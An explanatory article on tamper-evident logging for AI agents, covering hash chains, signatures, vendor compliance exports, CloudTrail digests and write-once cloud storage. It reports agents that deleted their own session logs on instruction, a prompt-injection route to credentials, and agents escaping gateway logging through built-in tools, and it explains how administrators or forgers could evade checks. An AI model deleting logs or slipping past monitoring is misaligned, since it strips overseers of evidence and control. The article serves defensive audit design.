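# Tamper-evident storage for AI agent logs: what separation from the agent and platform would require

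## What an agent's log is and who can change it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools, such as a shell, a database or an email service. The model only produces text. A program around it, the harness, reads that text, runs whichever tool the model asked for, returns the result to the model and repeats this until the task ends. In most systems the harness also writes the log, a running record of instructions, tool calls and results. Many firms use a vendor's hosted service, the platform, to run the harness, the model or both.

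An agent's log helps engineers find bugs and serves as evidence after something goes wrong. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* (2026) tells security chiefs to record which agent acted, on which model version, at what time, with what data and tools, and whether each action succeeded. It also says the log must be immutable and complete. That is hard to guarantee when the software under investigation wrote the log itself, often on the servers of a company that may share the blame.

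Tamper-evident logging makes later changes to a log detectable. The organisation that deploys the agent (the customer) has roughly four options: leave the log with the vendor, move it to its own storage, give outsiders proofs of what the log contained on a given day, or have something other than the harness write a second record. Each option guards against different people, so it helps to know who can change the log.

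### One email, four records

Suppose a firm uses a document agent, hosted by a vendor, that reads a shared folder and emails documents to people. An employee tells it to send the March accounts to the firm's auditor. The agent opens the accounts and also the payroll file, which the task did not call for. Then it sends the email.

The harness passes the instruction to the model provider, the company whose servers run the model, and gets back a request to open two files. The harness opens the files and sends their text to the model. The model's next output is a request to send an email, and the harness passes the message to the firm's mail gateway. These steps can produce four records.

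| Record | Who writes it | What it covers | Who could alter or delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's request log | The provider's servers | Text that went into the model and the tool calls that came out | The provider's staff |
| Harness's log | The harness | The instruction, each tool call, each result | Whoever controls the harness |
| Platform's stored copy | The platform's servers | The same events, plus account data | The vendor's staff; anyone with the firm's API key, if the service allows deletion |
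| Mail gateway's trace | The gateway | Sender, recipient, time, delivery status | The mail provider's staff |

The harness's log and the platform's copy often sit in one database, but different people control them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service, Managed Agents, in which the harness writes each event to a session log stored outside itself, so the log survives if the harness crashes. The harness still composes every entry, but the platform and the customer's own staff determine whether the entry is kept. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, one API call permanently deletes a session's record and events, while archiving the session preserves its history. Someone at the firm could therefore delete the payroll entry without breaking into anything.

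Model providers may keep records for only a short time. OpenAI keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days by default to monitor for abuse, and approved customers can have their content excluded. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic requires 30-day retention for business users of two of its most capable models. Some vendors let customers export logs, but the logs can be available for a limited time. OpenAI holds data on its Compliance Logs Platform for 30 days and expects customers who want it for longer to keep downloading it.

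According to Microsoft's *Message Trace FAQ in Exchange Online*, a sent message appears in the hosted mail service's trace after five to ten minutes, and the service purges the trace after 90 days, a period that customers cannot change. The email itself also carries a trace to the auditor's mailbox. The internet standard reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *5.2.8 DATA Command* requires each mail server that receives a message to add a "Received:" line at the top and leave earlier ones unchanged, but a dishonest server can break this rule.

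An investigator four months later may therefore find only the platform's copy of the harness's record and whatever the auditor kept. The number of independent sources also depends on how many companies produced the records. If the vendor developed the model, runs the harness and stores the log, three of the four records come from one company, and only the mail gateway's trace is independent of it.

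### Hashes, signatures and a four-entry chain

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which works as a fingerprint. According to *Hash function*, from the US standards institute NIST, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, or two different inputs with the same hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so a matching hash doesn't show who made it.

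A digital signature fills that gap. The signer creates it with a private key that no other key can substitute for, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, the check gives assurance of who signed the content and that it has not changed since.

Both tools are secure only while certain computations remain infeasible, and that can change. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards, which include two for signatures, are unaffected. A firm that needs to rely on its logs in ten years has good reason to sign them using one of those two standards.

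In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Here is the document agent's log as a chain, in which the harness signs every entry. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters, though a real hash in the common SHA-256 format has 64.

1. Previous hash 0000. Instruction: send the March accounts to the auditor.
2. Previous hash a91c. Files opened: accounts-march.pdf, payroll.xlsx.
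3. Previous hash 5e07. Email sent to the auditor with accounts-march.pdf.
4. Previous hash c3d2. Mail gateway accepted the message.

Suppose somebody deletes "payroll.xlsx" from entry 2. The hash of entry 2 becomes, say, 7b44, but entry 3 still contains 5e07, so a verifier who recomputes the hashes finds a mismatch. The forger can write 7b44 into entry 3, but that changes the hash of entry 3, which no longer matches the c3d2 stored in entry 4. Entry 4 is the last entry, so once the forger corrects it too, all the hashes match. The signatures on entries 2, 3 and 4 are still invalid unless the forger has the signing key and re-signs them.

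| Check | Entry 2 changed | Later links also repaired | Links repaired, entries re-signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on entry 1 | passes | passes | passes |
| Signature on entry 2 | fails | fails | passes |
| Signatures on entries 3 and 4 | pass | fail | pass |
| Link from entry 2 to entry 1 | passes | passes | passes |
| Link from entry 3 to entry 2 | fails | passes | passes |
| Link from entry 4 to entry 3 | passes | passes | passes |
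| Hash of entry 4 against an outside copy | passes | fails | fails |

Anyone who controls the whole hash chain and its keys can produce a false log that passes all of the chain's internal checks. The change can be detected only by comparing the log with a copy of the original final hash, held by someone the forger can't influence.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested several attacks on a synthetic agent log of 10,000 entries. When they edited or deleted entries at ten positions, a plain hash chain exposed the tampering at nine. It missed the last entry because no later entry holds its hash. Nine out of ten overstates the protection, because the test left later entries unchanged, and a forger who recomputed their hashes would have passed every link check. The researchers also built forks, which are second versions of the log that share a beginning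 with the first and then diverge. The chain exposed none of these because each branch is consistent in itself. The researchers detected them only by comparing them with hashes they had published on a blockchain.

In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) puts the log on a host for which the agent has no credentials, but acknowledges that a privileged user could still rewrite the entire database, and that nobody could detect the rewrite unless someone outside holds the latest hash. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, also describes the cruder option of discarding the whole log and starting a new chain.

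### What the checks leave open

Hashes and signatures can reveal that a file was changed, but only to someone who runs the checks, and they can't prevent the change. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* observes that no cryptographic method can prevent someone from deleting log entries. Prevention requires a medium that accepts each record only once, and the paper's examples are a write-once disk, a writable CD-ROM and a paper printout. It also mentions Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Write-once cloud storage now serves the same purpose.

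The chain also tests only integrity, meaning that nobody has changed, removed or reordered entries since the harness wrote them. It does not test completeness, meaning that every relevant action has an entry. If the harness had never logged the payroll file, every hash and signature would still be valid, and the log would still be misleading. Kodathala encountered this problem in two agent runtimes. Their built-in shell, file and web tools stayed switched on alongside an outside gateway that logged every call it handled. The model used the built-in tools for the sensitive action, so the gateway had nothing to log. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit non-goal, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) offers a proof that signatures and hash chains cannot provide it.

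Availability means that the people who need the log can get it, and confidentiality means that other people can't. The two conflict here because a thorough log of the document agent contains the payroll data the agent read, so anyone who can read the log can read that data. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents, store them separately and chain only their hashes. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets only the keys to those three. But if the firm loses the encrypted store and has no second copy, the hashes prove only that a log existed, and nobody can recover its contents.

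### Who might alter the log

Five parties could have the means, and "separate" means something different against each. They come here in rough order of power, weakest first.

**The agent** can access the log only through a tool or credential that someone has given it. In practice, people grant more access than they intend. Anthropic's engineers at first ran the session log, the harness and the agent's workspace in a single container, so model-generated code ran alongside live credentials. An attacker could have obtained those credentials by hiding instructions in a document that got the model to read its own environment. Anthropic has since made the credentials inaccessible from the workspace. Separating the log from the agent requires that no tool the agent can call and no key it can read gives access to the log store. The agent must also be unable to read the API key that deletes sessions.

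An intruder who takes over the harness gains all of its access and can write false entries with valid signatures. Older entries are safe only if the harness had permission to add entries but not to change them. STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components* describes a control in NIST's catalogue that requires audit records to be stored on a physically different system from the one under audit. The purpose is to prevent a break-in at one system from also compromising the other, so a second folder on the same server would not qualify.

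**The customer's administrator** needs no exploit, and may delete sessions, shorten retention or switch off an export in the normal course of work. This person may also have a motive, because the firm answers for what its agent did. Moving the log into the firm's own storage does not by itself protect it from the administrator, who may well run that storage. Dividing duties helps. The same NIST catalogue, as reproduced by Open Security Architecture, allows only a chosen subset of privileged users to manage audit logging. The agent's administrator should not be in that subset.

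**The storage provider** owns the disks and is often a cloud company that the vendor or the customer uses. It could destroy the log, or restore an old copy and present it as current. Without the signing keys, it cannot write a false entry that passes verification. Separation from the storage provider therefore requires storing the keys elsewhere and having another party record the log's current length and latest hash.

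**The platform's staff** (right-hand column of the table) can do nearly all of the above. They can change the harness's code before it writes an entry, rewrite the stored log afterwards, and re-sign the result if the platform holds the keys. A second, append-only database at the same vendor helps little. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that an auditor still has to trust the operator if the log stays inside the operator's own trust domain. Separation from the staff requires sending the log, or at least its latest hash, outside the company before anyone there has a reason to change the log. The hash could go, for example, to a witness, an outside party that stores such hashes.

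### The limit that Schneier and Kelsey drew

In the 1990s the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey worked on a closely related problem, in which a machine keeps its own log and an attacker may one day capture the machine. Their solution, also published as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), closes part of the gap in the four-entry chain by deleting old keys from the machine.

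The logging machine starts with a secret key, A₀, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it uses the current key to compute an authentication code that covers the whole chain up to that point. Nobody without the key can produce this code. After each entry, the machine replaces the key with its hash, so that A₁ = H(A₀) and A₂ = H(A₁), and erases the old key. An intruder who arrives after entry 4 finds only A₅. To fake entry 2, the intruder would need A₂, which can't feasibly be recovered from A₅ because the hash function is one-way. The intruder can still delete entries, but the trusted machine will detect the gap the next time it checks the log.

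The trusted machine has A₀ and can derive every later key from it, so it could forge the whole log. If the document agent's vendor keeps A₀, the scheme protects the log from intruders but not from the vendor's staff.

The other, more basic limit is that no security measure can protect what a machine writes after an attacker controls it, because the attacker then decides what it writes. Schneier and Kelsey treated protecting earlier entries as a trade-off: the more often you expect a break-in, the more often the machine should send its entries somewhere safe. They noted that a machine with a reliable, permanent connection can send each entry as it writes it. This is far less of a burden now because a hosted agent is always online. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who adopt the same limit for AI agents, calculate that at one event per second, publishing a hash every 10 entries leaves 10 seconds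 of log exposed, while publishing one every 1,000 entries leaves about 17 minutes exposed.

These cryptographic methods work well against an intruder because they can preserve the record of the honest period before the break-in. If the platform's own staff are under suspicion, there may have been no honest period. The vendor controlled the machine from the first entry, and no arrangement of keys can make that entry true. Sending a hash of the log outside the vendor's control still commits the vendor to its first version. Anyone at the vendor who wants to leave out the payroll file must do so before the hash is sent, without knowing whether anyone will ever ask about that email.

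## The case for logs kept by the vendor

A vendor that could rewrite a log may still be the best party to keep it. In many incidents nobody suspects the vendor, and the firm using the agent wants to know whether an employee misused it or a hidden instruction in a document hijacked it. In those cases, anyone with a reason to tamper with the log works at the firm or gained access through it, and has no access to the vendor's servers.

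The advantage is clearest with coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often runs on a developer's own laptop, where the developer could edit any log file and the agent might be able to. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, Anthropic's servers record each conversation as the requests arrive, with nothing to install on the laptop. Customers can read these transcripts through an API but can't change them. If a user deletes a conversation in Anthropic's add-ins for Word or Google Docs, the server's copy remains until its retention period ends.

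The vendor's copy can also be more complete than the one a customer would collect. Anthropic can stream events to a customer's own servers, but by default the stream includes only details about a tool's result, such as its size and whether the call succeeded, while the transcript contains the text. For the document agent, the default stream would show that a tool returned nine kilobytes, but not that the result contained salaries.

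Speed also matters, because someone trying to stop an agent during an incident needs a searchable record more than a signed one. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* says customers can query events within a minute, and OpenAI says its log files are delayed by minutes.

### From the harness to the dashboard

Amazon Web Services (AWS) documents most stages of its logging pipeline for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. The customer first adds instrumentation, code inside the harness that reports what the harness does. AWS's *Add observability to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resources* tells customers to install AWS's version of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such reports, and to start the agent with a command that turns on the instrumentation.

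When the document agent's harness opens payroll.xlsx, the instrumentation produces a span, which is a record of one operation with its start time, end time and details such as the tool's name. The model call and the email each get their own span. A shared identifier links the spans of one run into a trace.

All later stages depend on this one, where the customer's developers choose what the code reports and an intruder in the harness can falsify it. Without instrumentation, the customer gets only the metrics AWS supplies by default for agents, gateways and built-in tools, such as the number of sessions and the error rate. The firm could learn from these that the document agent ran on Tuesday, but not which files it opened.

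Many systems next pass the spans to a collector, a separate program that batches, filters and forwards them. Whoever configures the collector can drop spans or strip out text. Anthropic's event stream goes to a collector that the customer runs. AWS does not support its own collector for agents, so the instrumentation sends spans directly to CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, which stores them.

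Jinno (2026), in *I tried out the new feature where Amazon Bedrock AgentCore trace spans*, describes a change AWS made to AgentCore in July 2026. CloudWatch now keeps each agent's traces, prompts and logs in a single log group, whereas traces used to go to a group shared by the whole account. This makes debugging easier, but deleting one group now removes nearly all of that agent's records.

AWS's *Security Best Practices for CloudWatch Logs* says that nobody can modify a log event once CloudWatch has created it, although customers can have the service mask sensitive data, such as card numbers, on arrival. Customers can still have logs deleted. CloudWatch keeps logs indefinitely by default, but AWS's *Working with log groups and log streams* says that a customer can shorten the retention period at any time. The service then deletes anything older, typically within 72 hours. Another setting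 blocks deletion of a whole log group, but AWS's *Protecting log groups from deletion* says that it is off by default and that an administrator with the right permission can disable it after it has been turned on.

The dashboard can mislead in a milder way because customers can choose what percentage of traces AWS indexes. A trace may be missing from a search even though its spans are still in the log group. Customers also choose which fields each record contains in some exports, such as those to Amazon's file storage.

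With AgentCore, the customer's own staff have most of the opportunities to lose evidence. A vendor's service protects logs from the customer's administrators only if they can't use it to delete the logs, and AWS gives them a way to do so.

### What only the vendor can record

The vendor has some evidence that customers cannot collect, most importantly the model's reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate text before they answer, and TechTarget lists model reasoning among the things an audit log should contain. Model providers often withhold the full text and may instead send the customer's software a summary, or an encrypted block that it can store and return with the next request but cannot read. Anthropic's compliance transcripts omit the reasoning altogether.

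Without the reasoning, an investigator loses evidence that might show whether the document agent opened the payroll file because it misread "accounts" or because a hidden instruction told it to. Such text does not always accurately explain why a model acted, however. A customer who stores the encrypted block can later show which block they received, but only the vendor can decrypt it.

The transcripts also omit the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) and the tool definitions, so an investigator can see which tools the agent used but not which others it could have used. Images and PDFs appear only as placeholders, so if the harness had sent accounts-march.pdf to the model as a file, the transcript would not include its contents.

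IntuitionLabs, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the abuse-monitoring logs OpenAI keeps also contain the outputs of safety classifiers, which are programs that flag suspect content.

Only the provider knows exactly which model weights and settings were in use when an agent produced a reply. Anthropic's transcripts name the model behind each reply, and OpenAI's *Governance* lists the model among the fields that customers can export for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but customers see only the model's name.

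Anthropic deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, unless the law, its usage policy or an agreement with the customer requires otherwise. Even a vendor that is honest and wants to help may therefore no longer have the best evidence.

### What the services promise

The exports that OpenAI and Anthropic sell to businesses differ a good deal from each other and from AgentCore.

| Service | How long it keeps data | What customers can delete | Protection against changes | Agent activity it leaves out |
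|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Compliance Logs Platform | 30 days | Workspace content such as conversations, but not OpenAI's internal security logs | OpenAI calls the log immutable and append-only | Codex use that signs in with an API key |
| Anthropic: Activity Feed | 6 years | Nothing already recorded, though some customers can stop future recording | Anthropic controls the retention period | The text of prompts and replies |
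| Anthropic: sessions on users' machines | 6 years by default; 30 days under its health-privacy setting | Nothing directly, but they can shorten retention | Read-only access | Claude Code with an API key or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud |
| Anthropic: sessions in the cloud | No default period | Users can delete sessions | Read-only access | Claude Code cloud sessions |
| AWS: AgentCore data in CloudWatch | Indefinitely by default | Whole log groups, or older entries through the retention setting | Nobody can edit events; deletion protection is optional | Steps that the customer has not instrumented |

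Whether a service records an agent's activity can depend on how the user logged in. OpenAI requires its own staff to sign in to Codex through ChatGPT, partly so that their activity reaches the compliance logs. If a developer at another firm uses an API key instead, their activity does not appear in those logs.

The gap is wider for agents that customers build themselves. If the firm had built the document agent on Anthropic's API, the Activity Feed would contain administrative events but no prompts or replies. The firm would have to rely on the agent's session log, which can be deleted.

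Coverage also changes. The export left out Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, until Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced their addition. A firm that checked the terms a year ago may now have more or less coverage than it thinks.

Anthropic keeps a trace of some deletions but not others. If a user deletes a chat, its content is gone, but the chat stays in the list with the time of its deletion. A deleted cloud session disappears from the list, so an investigator cannot tell from the list that it ever existed. For sessions on users' machines, the same "not found" reply can mean that the session never existed, it has expired, the vendor had agreed to store nothing, or the investigator's key does not cover it.

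One argument for vendor storage is that the firm's administrator can hide evidence by shortening the retention period, but this doesn't destroy it. Anthropic lets customers cut retention to 30 days, and messages older than the new limit immediately disappear from the export for sessions on users' machines. But Anthropic still keeps each message for the retention period that applied when it captured the message.

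An administrator can switch off the Activity Feed, but the feed still records who changed the setting and when, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*. It records almost nothing else while it is off, and the events it misses cannot be recovered.

None of these exports is easy to check for completeness. Anthropic's lists come without a total count or a checksum. A customer who downloads events hour by hour can miss one that Anthropic indexed late, and later downloads won't include it unless their time windows overlap. Anthropic advises customers to overlap the windows, note how many records each download contained and store a hash of every record. The hashes can prove that a record hasn't changed since the download, but not that it was unchanged before then.

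OpenAI's promise of immutability has a similar limit. A customer can test it for only 30 days, by downloading the same log file at different times and comparing the hashes.

Some firms use a separate tracing company, such as LangSmith or Langfuse. That removes one conflict of interest, because the company storing the log didn't build the model. But *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) says that both services collect their traces from inside the agent's process. They can't store anything that the harness fails to send, or see reasoning that the model provider withholds.

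### CloudTrail's signed digests

Vendors can back their promises to keep logs intact with integrity checks. AWS CloudTrail probably has the best-known one. It records API calls in a customer's AWS account, including any call that turns off deletion protection for an agent's log group.

CloudTrail delivers log files to a storage bucket the customer chooses. If the customer turns on validation, CloudTrail also delivers a digest file every hour, according to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*. Each digest lists that hour's log files with their SHA-256 hashes and includes the previous digest's signature, so the digests form a chain.

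AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* gives the exact recipe. AWS joins four items into one string: the time at which the digest's period ends, the digest's storage location, the digest's own hash and the previous digest's signature. It hashes the string and signs the result with a private key that the customer never holds. For digest number n:

signature(n) = Sign( SHA-256( end time, location, SHA-256(digest n), signature(n−1) ) )

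Suppose an administrator turned off the protection at 14:45, deleted the agent's log group and now wants to hide it. If the administrator edits the CloudTrail log file, its hash no longer matches the one in the digest. Correcting the hash in the digest makes the digest's signature invalid, and the administrator can't produce a new one without AWS's key. Deleting the digest doesn't work either, because the next digest contains its name and the checking tool reports it as missing.

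A plain hash chain cannot protect its last entry. The hourly schedule also limits this weakness, because the newest digest is exposed only until AWS delivers the next one. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, AWS delivers a digest even for an hour with no activity, so inactivity cannot explain a missing digest.

The administrator's best option is to switch off either CloudTrail or its log validation. Stopping CloudTrail ends the chain, but AWS then delivers a final digest that can cover events up to and including the stop command. Switching off only validation is less conspicuous. CloudTrail keeps delivering log files, but without digests. In AWS's example, a customer turns validation off at noon on January 2 and back on at noon on January 10, and the log files from those eight days never get a digest. Someone could edit those files later and the tool would have no digests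 to compare them with, although the gap would be obvious to anyone who looked.

Turning on validation only produces the digests, and the customer must run the check. AWS warns that its command-line tool examines only files listed in a digest, so if a forger adds an extra log file to the bucket, the tool skips it without reporting it. To check a suspicious file, an investigator has to run the tool in verbose mode and see whether the file appears in the output. If a digest's signature is invalid, AWS advises making no claims about the activity in the log files that digest lists.

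A bigger limitation for AI agents is that the digests cover only the files that CloudTrail itself delivers. AgentCore's traces are in CloudWatch, so CloudTrail could help prove who deleted the document agent's log group but not what the log had recorded about the payroll file.

AWS says it is "computationally infeasible" to modify, delete or forge the log files without detection. That is reasonable for everyone except AWS, which writes the log files, holds the private keys and distributes the public keys that customers use for checking. AWS could leave a call out before computing any hash. It could also rewrite a month of files and sign every digest again, as could anyone who controls a whole chain and its keys. AWS describes how customers can store signatures and public keys for offline checks, but then the protection against AWS comes from the customer's saved copy.

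The digests also carry the long-term risk of older signatures, because AWS signs them with RSA, which is not one of NIST's post-quantum standards.

### When the vendor is in the dispute

Suppose the firm complains that the document agent opened the payroll file unprompted, and the vendor answers that the firm had instructed the agent to open it. The vendor may hold the only log that could settle the question. Figuera's main objection to current observability tools is that whoever produces the activity also records it, so an operator with a motive can rewrite the traces before the agent's owner sees them.

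Figuera's objection is too sweeping when applied to hijacked agents. Anthropic's own servers generate the model's tool calls, so a compromised harness on a laptop cannot hide from Anthropic that the model asked to open payroll.xlsx. The harness could still falsify the file's contents, because it sends the results back. But if the dispute is with Anthropic, the objection applies in full, because Anthropic then keeps the evidence about itself.

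Vendors can point to outside audits. *Codex Enterprise Compliance* (Vaughan, 2026) lists OpenAI's certifications, including a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an independent auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. As of early 2026, the latest report covered January to June 2025 and dealt with security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. Vaughan's list doesn't include SOC 2's fifth category, processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. That is the category most relevant to whether a log is accurate, but even a report that covered it would describe the company's controls in general and wouldn't confirm that the log's record of a particular email is accurate.

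Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a feed of events that lets enrolled customers see when people at Anthropic accessed their prompts and responses. Customers cannot stop the recording by switching off the Compliance API. The feed could help a customer find out whether an Anthropic employee had looked at a disputed conversation. But Anthropic writes the feed itself, and the feed doesn't cover automated safety systems.

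A contract can require the vendor to keep accurate logs and can set damages for false ones, which gives the customer grounds to sue. But the customer must first show that a log is false, and most of the evidence for that is on the vendor's servers.

Reputation is probably the vendors' best argument. A company with thousands of business customers would lose far more from one proven forgery than it could gain in an ordinary dispute over one customer's agent, so routine falsification seems unlikely. The argument is weaker when an incident is serious enough to threaten the vendor, or when a single employee wants to cover up their own mistake. It also depends on forgers being caught. Staff who alter a log have little risk of that when nobody outside the company can check it, but the risk rises considerably if the customer has its own copy.

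## The case for storage the customer controls

A firm with its own copy of the log can catch a vendor that changes its account of what happened. Supporters of customer-controlled storage also argue that whoever answers for the agent should hold the evidence, be able to read it without the vendor's permission, and keep it after changing vendors. If the document agent sends payroll data to an outsider, the employees on that payroll will ask the firm to explain, and so may a regulator, and few of them will care whose servers the harness ran on.

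*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work similarly. It recommends that developers build logging into an agent and that the organisations deploying the agent configure the logging, including its tamper evidence and the protection of the logs.

The most practical worry is losing access to logs after changing vendors. If a firm leaves OpenAI in June and receives a complaint in September about an email from March, it has only the logs it downloaded within the 30-day window. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends that the agent's software send signed, structured records to the tools the firm already uses to collect and search its logs. This avoids dependence on one vendor and keeps the records under the firm's existing rules on retention and access. The paper deliberately leaves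 open where the firm stores the records, so its argument supports portability more than any particular level of protection.

*NovaFabric* (2026) describes a more ambitious format that packs each agent run into a portable file and seals it so that later changes are detectable. An auditor can check the exported file offline, whichever model or framework produced the run.

### Files and databases that somebody can still edit

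The easiest way to keep a log is to have the harness write a file on the machine where it runs. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined open-source agents that run in environments the user controls. Most of them write a simple JSON log, which a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite.

The researchers then attacked four of these agents. They gave each one a secret over a chat channel, which was saved in the session log, and told the agent to delete the log's contents. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. It succeeded on OpenClaw, on IronClaw (a security-focused reimplementation) and on NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container. It failed on Nanobot, a deliberately small agent, but the researchers had turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default. When they repeated the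 attack on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models, it succeeded in five of the six combinations, so choosing a different model offers little protection.

Pirch and colleagues point to a long-standing Linux command, "chattr +a", which makes a file append-only, so programs can add lines but can't change or remove existing ones. It would probably have stopped this attack. It doesn't stop the machine's administrator, who can undo it with one command, or an agent that someone has carelessly given administrator rights.

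A firm that self-hosts its trace database runs the collector, the database and the dashboard on its own servers. Its staff can search the traces much as they would on a vendor's service, and no vendor can read the payroll data or shorten the retention period. But anyone with the database administrator's password can change a row, and restoring yesterday's backup removes today's entries. If the harness logs in with an account that can update and delete rows, a compromised tool that finds that account's password can also change or delete them.

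In a small firm, the person who runs the agent often runs the database too. Truyo's *AU.L2-3.3.9* quotes NIST's warning that people with privileged access who are also the subject of an audit can stop the logging or modify the records.

### Building a stronger archive

A stronger design first moves the record out of the agent's environment. The harness sends each event over the network to a collector on another machine, which the agent's tools cannot reach. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies, recommends isolating agents in enclaves that have no write access to logs. The harness still has to submit events, so in practice it should be able to send them to the collector but have no access to anything stored there.

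The collector then needs a credential for the archive, which should allow it only to add files. An intruder who steals this credential can fill the archive with junk or false entries, but can't read the payroll data or delete last month's log.

In Amazon's S3 storage service, a customer can give a bucket (a top-level folder) a default retention period for new files. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, a period specified in the upload itself overrides that default. If the collector has permission to set retention periods, whoever controls it could upload a log that becomes deletable the next day. It is safer to withhold that permission and rely on the default. The customer can also enforce a minimum period with a bucket policy, which is a set of access rules attached to the bucket.

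The agent's administrator may still control the bucket, so the next step is to put it in a separate cloud account with its own users and permissions. AWS's *SEC04-BP02 Capture logs, findings, and metrics in standardized locations* recommends this for all security-related logs. AWS calls this the Log Archive account, and its *Security OU and accounts* says that the security organisation should own it. The team that runs the document agent would then have no login that could change the archive.

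*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) applies NIST's general controls on separation of duties and audit record protection to agents. Open Security Architecture reproduces a further NIST option, which requires two people to approve deleting or moving audit records.

The security team could still delete the log, by mistake or under pressure, so the bucket needs a retention lock, which blocks deletion until a set date, even by an administrator.

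The team could also read everything in the archive, including any salary records the agent opened. If a different group holds the encryption keys in a third account, reading the log requires both access to the file and permission to use the key. This protects the payroll data, but it also lets the key administrators make the whole log unreadable.

Finally, the firm needs alerts when someone changes the configuration. According to AWS's *Object Lock considerations*, S3 can send a notification whenever someone explicitly changes a file's retention, and customers can build further alerts from CloudTrail's record of configuration changes. AWS also suggests monitoring changes to access policies and unauthorised activity in the Log Archive account. The alerts should go to someone who can't make those changes. The Australian guidance adds that requests to delete logs should wait for human review.

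The archive also needs a record of who opened it. S3's own access logs cannot go into a bucket that uses Object Lock, so the firm has to keep them elsewhere and protect them separately.

### How Amazon S3 Object Lock works

Object Lock protects individual versions of a file. It requires S3's versioning feature, which keeps the old copy when someone uploads a new file under the same name. Once a customer enables Object Lock on a bucket, they can't disable it or suspend versioning. A version can have a retention period, a legal hold or both.

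Every retention period has one of two modes. In governance mode, most users can't delete the version or change its lock, but a user with a special bypass permission can. The user must declare the bypass in the request, but Amazon's web console adds that declaration automatically, so an administrator with the permission can delete a log there without any extra step.

In compliance mode, no user can delete or overwrite the version before its retention period ends, including the root user, who has full control of the account. Nobody can shorten the period or switch to governance mode, even to correct a mistake, but users with permission to set retention can extend the period. The maximum is 100 years. AWS suggests testing a period in governance mode first. A firm that locks personal data for too long may be unable to meet a legal duty to erase it.

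A legal hold lasts until someone removes it. Any user with the relevant permission can do that, so a hold on its own protects a version only from users who lack that permission. If the version also has a governance-mode retention period, bypassing governance mode doesn't remove the hold.

AWS also offers variable retention for customers who don't know when retention should end. The firm could place an "event hold" with a duration of one year on the document agent's logs, and release the hold when it retires the agent. If it released the hold on January 1, 2027, the logs would stay protected until January 1, 2028. Reducing the duration in the meantime cannot move that date earlier. But whoever can release the hold decides when the year starts, so the firm should restrict that permission too.

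Suppose the firm stores the document agent's log in a file called agent-march.json, and an administrator wants to get rid of the payroll entry.

| What the administrator tries | Governance mode | Compliance mode | Legal hold alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the original version by its ID | Fails without the bypass permission | Fails | Fails until someone lifts the hold |
| Shorten the retention period | Fails without the bypass permission | Fails | There is no period to shorten |
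| Delete the file by name | Appears to succeed | Appears to succeed | Appears to succeed |
| Upload an edited file under the same name | Succeeds, and the original remains | Succeeds, and the original remains | Succeeds, and the original remains |

The actions in the last two rows can mislead an investigator. When someone deletes a file by name, S3 reports success, adds a delete marker, and then behaves in most ways as if the file were gone. When someone uploads an edited copy, that copy becomes the current version. The original remains intact as an earlier version, but an investigator who downloads agent-march.json in the usual way will get either an error or the edited file.

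The investigator should list every version, start with the oldest and ask why any later ones exist. Delete markers themselves are not protected, so an administrator who adds one to hide a log can later remove it, along with the bucket's evidence of the attempt.

### Azure and Google Cloud

Microsoft's Azure stores files in containers, and a customer can set a retention policy for a whole container. Both locked and unlocked policies prevent files from being changed or deleted, but a customer can shorten or remove an unlocked policy. Microsoft intends unlocked policies only for short tests and recommends locking them, typically within 24 hours. Once a policy is locked, the customer can extend the retention period up to five times but never shorten it.

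Azure has an option that suits logs particularly well. According to Microsoft's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*, customers can let programs add to the end of a protected log file without changing its existing contents. The retention period runs from the last addition, so if a log has a 90-day policy and the collector adds to it for 10 days, the whole file remains protected until day 100.

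Customers can also set Azure policies on individual versions. Deleting the current version then turns it into a previous version, which Microsoft says Azure keeps until someone explicitly deletes it. Azure keeps a policy audit log for containers but doesn't audit changes to retention policies or legal holds on individual versions. The container-level policy therefore seems the better choice when an archive's administrators are under suspicion.

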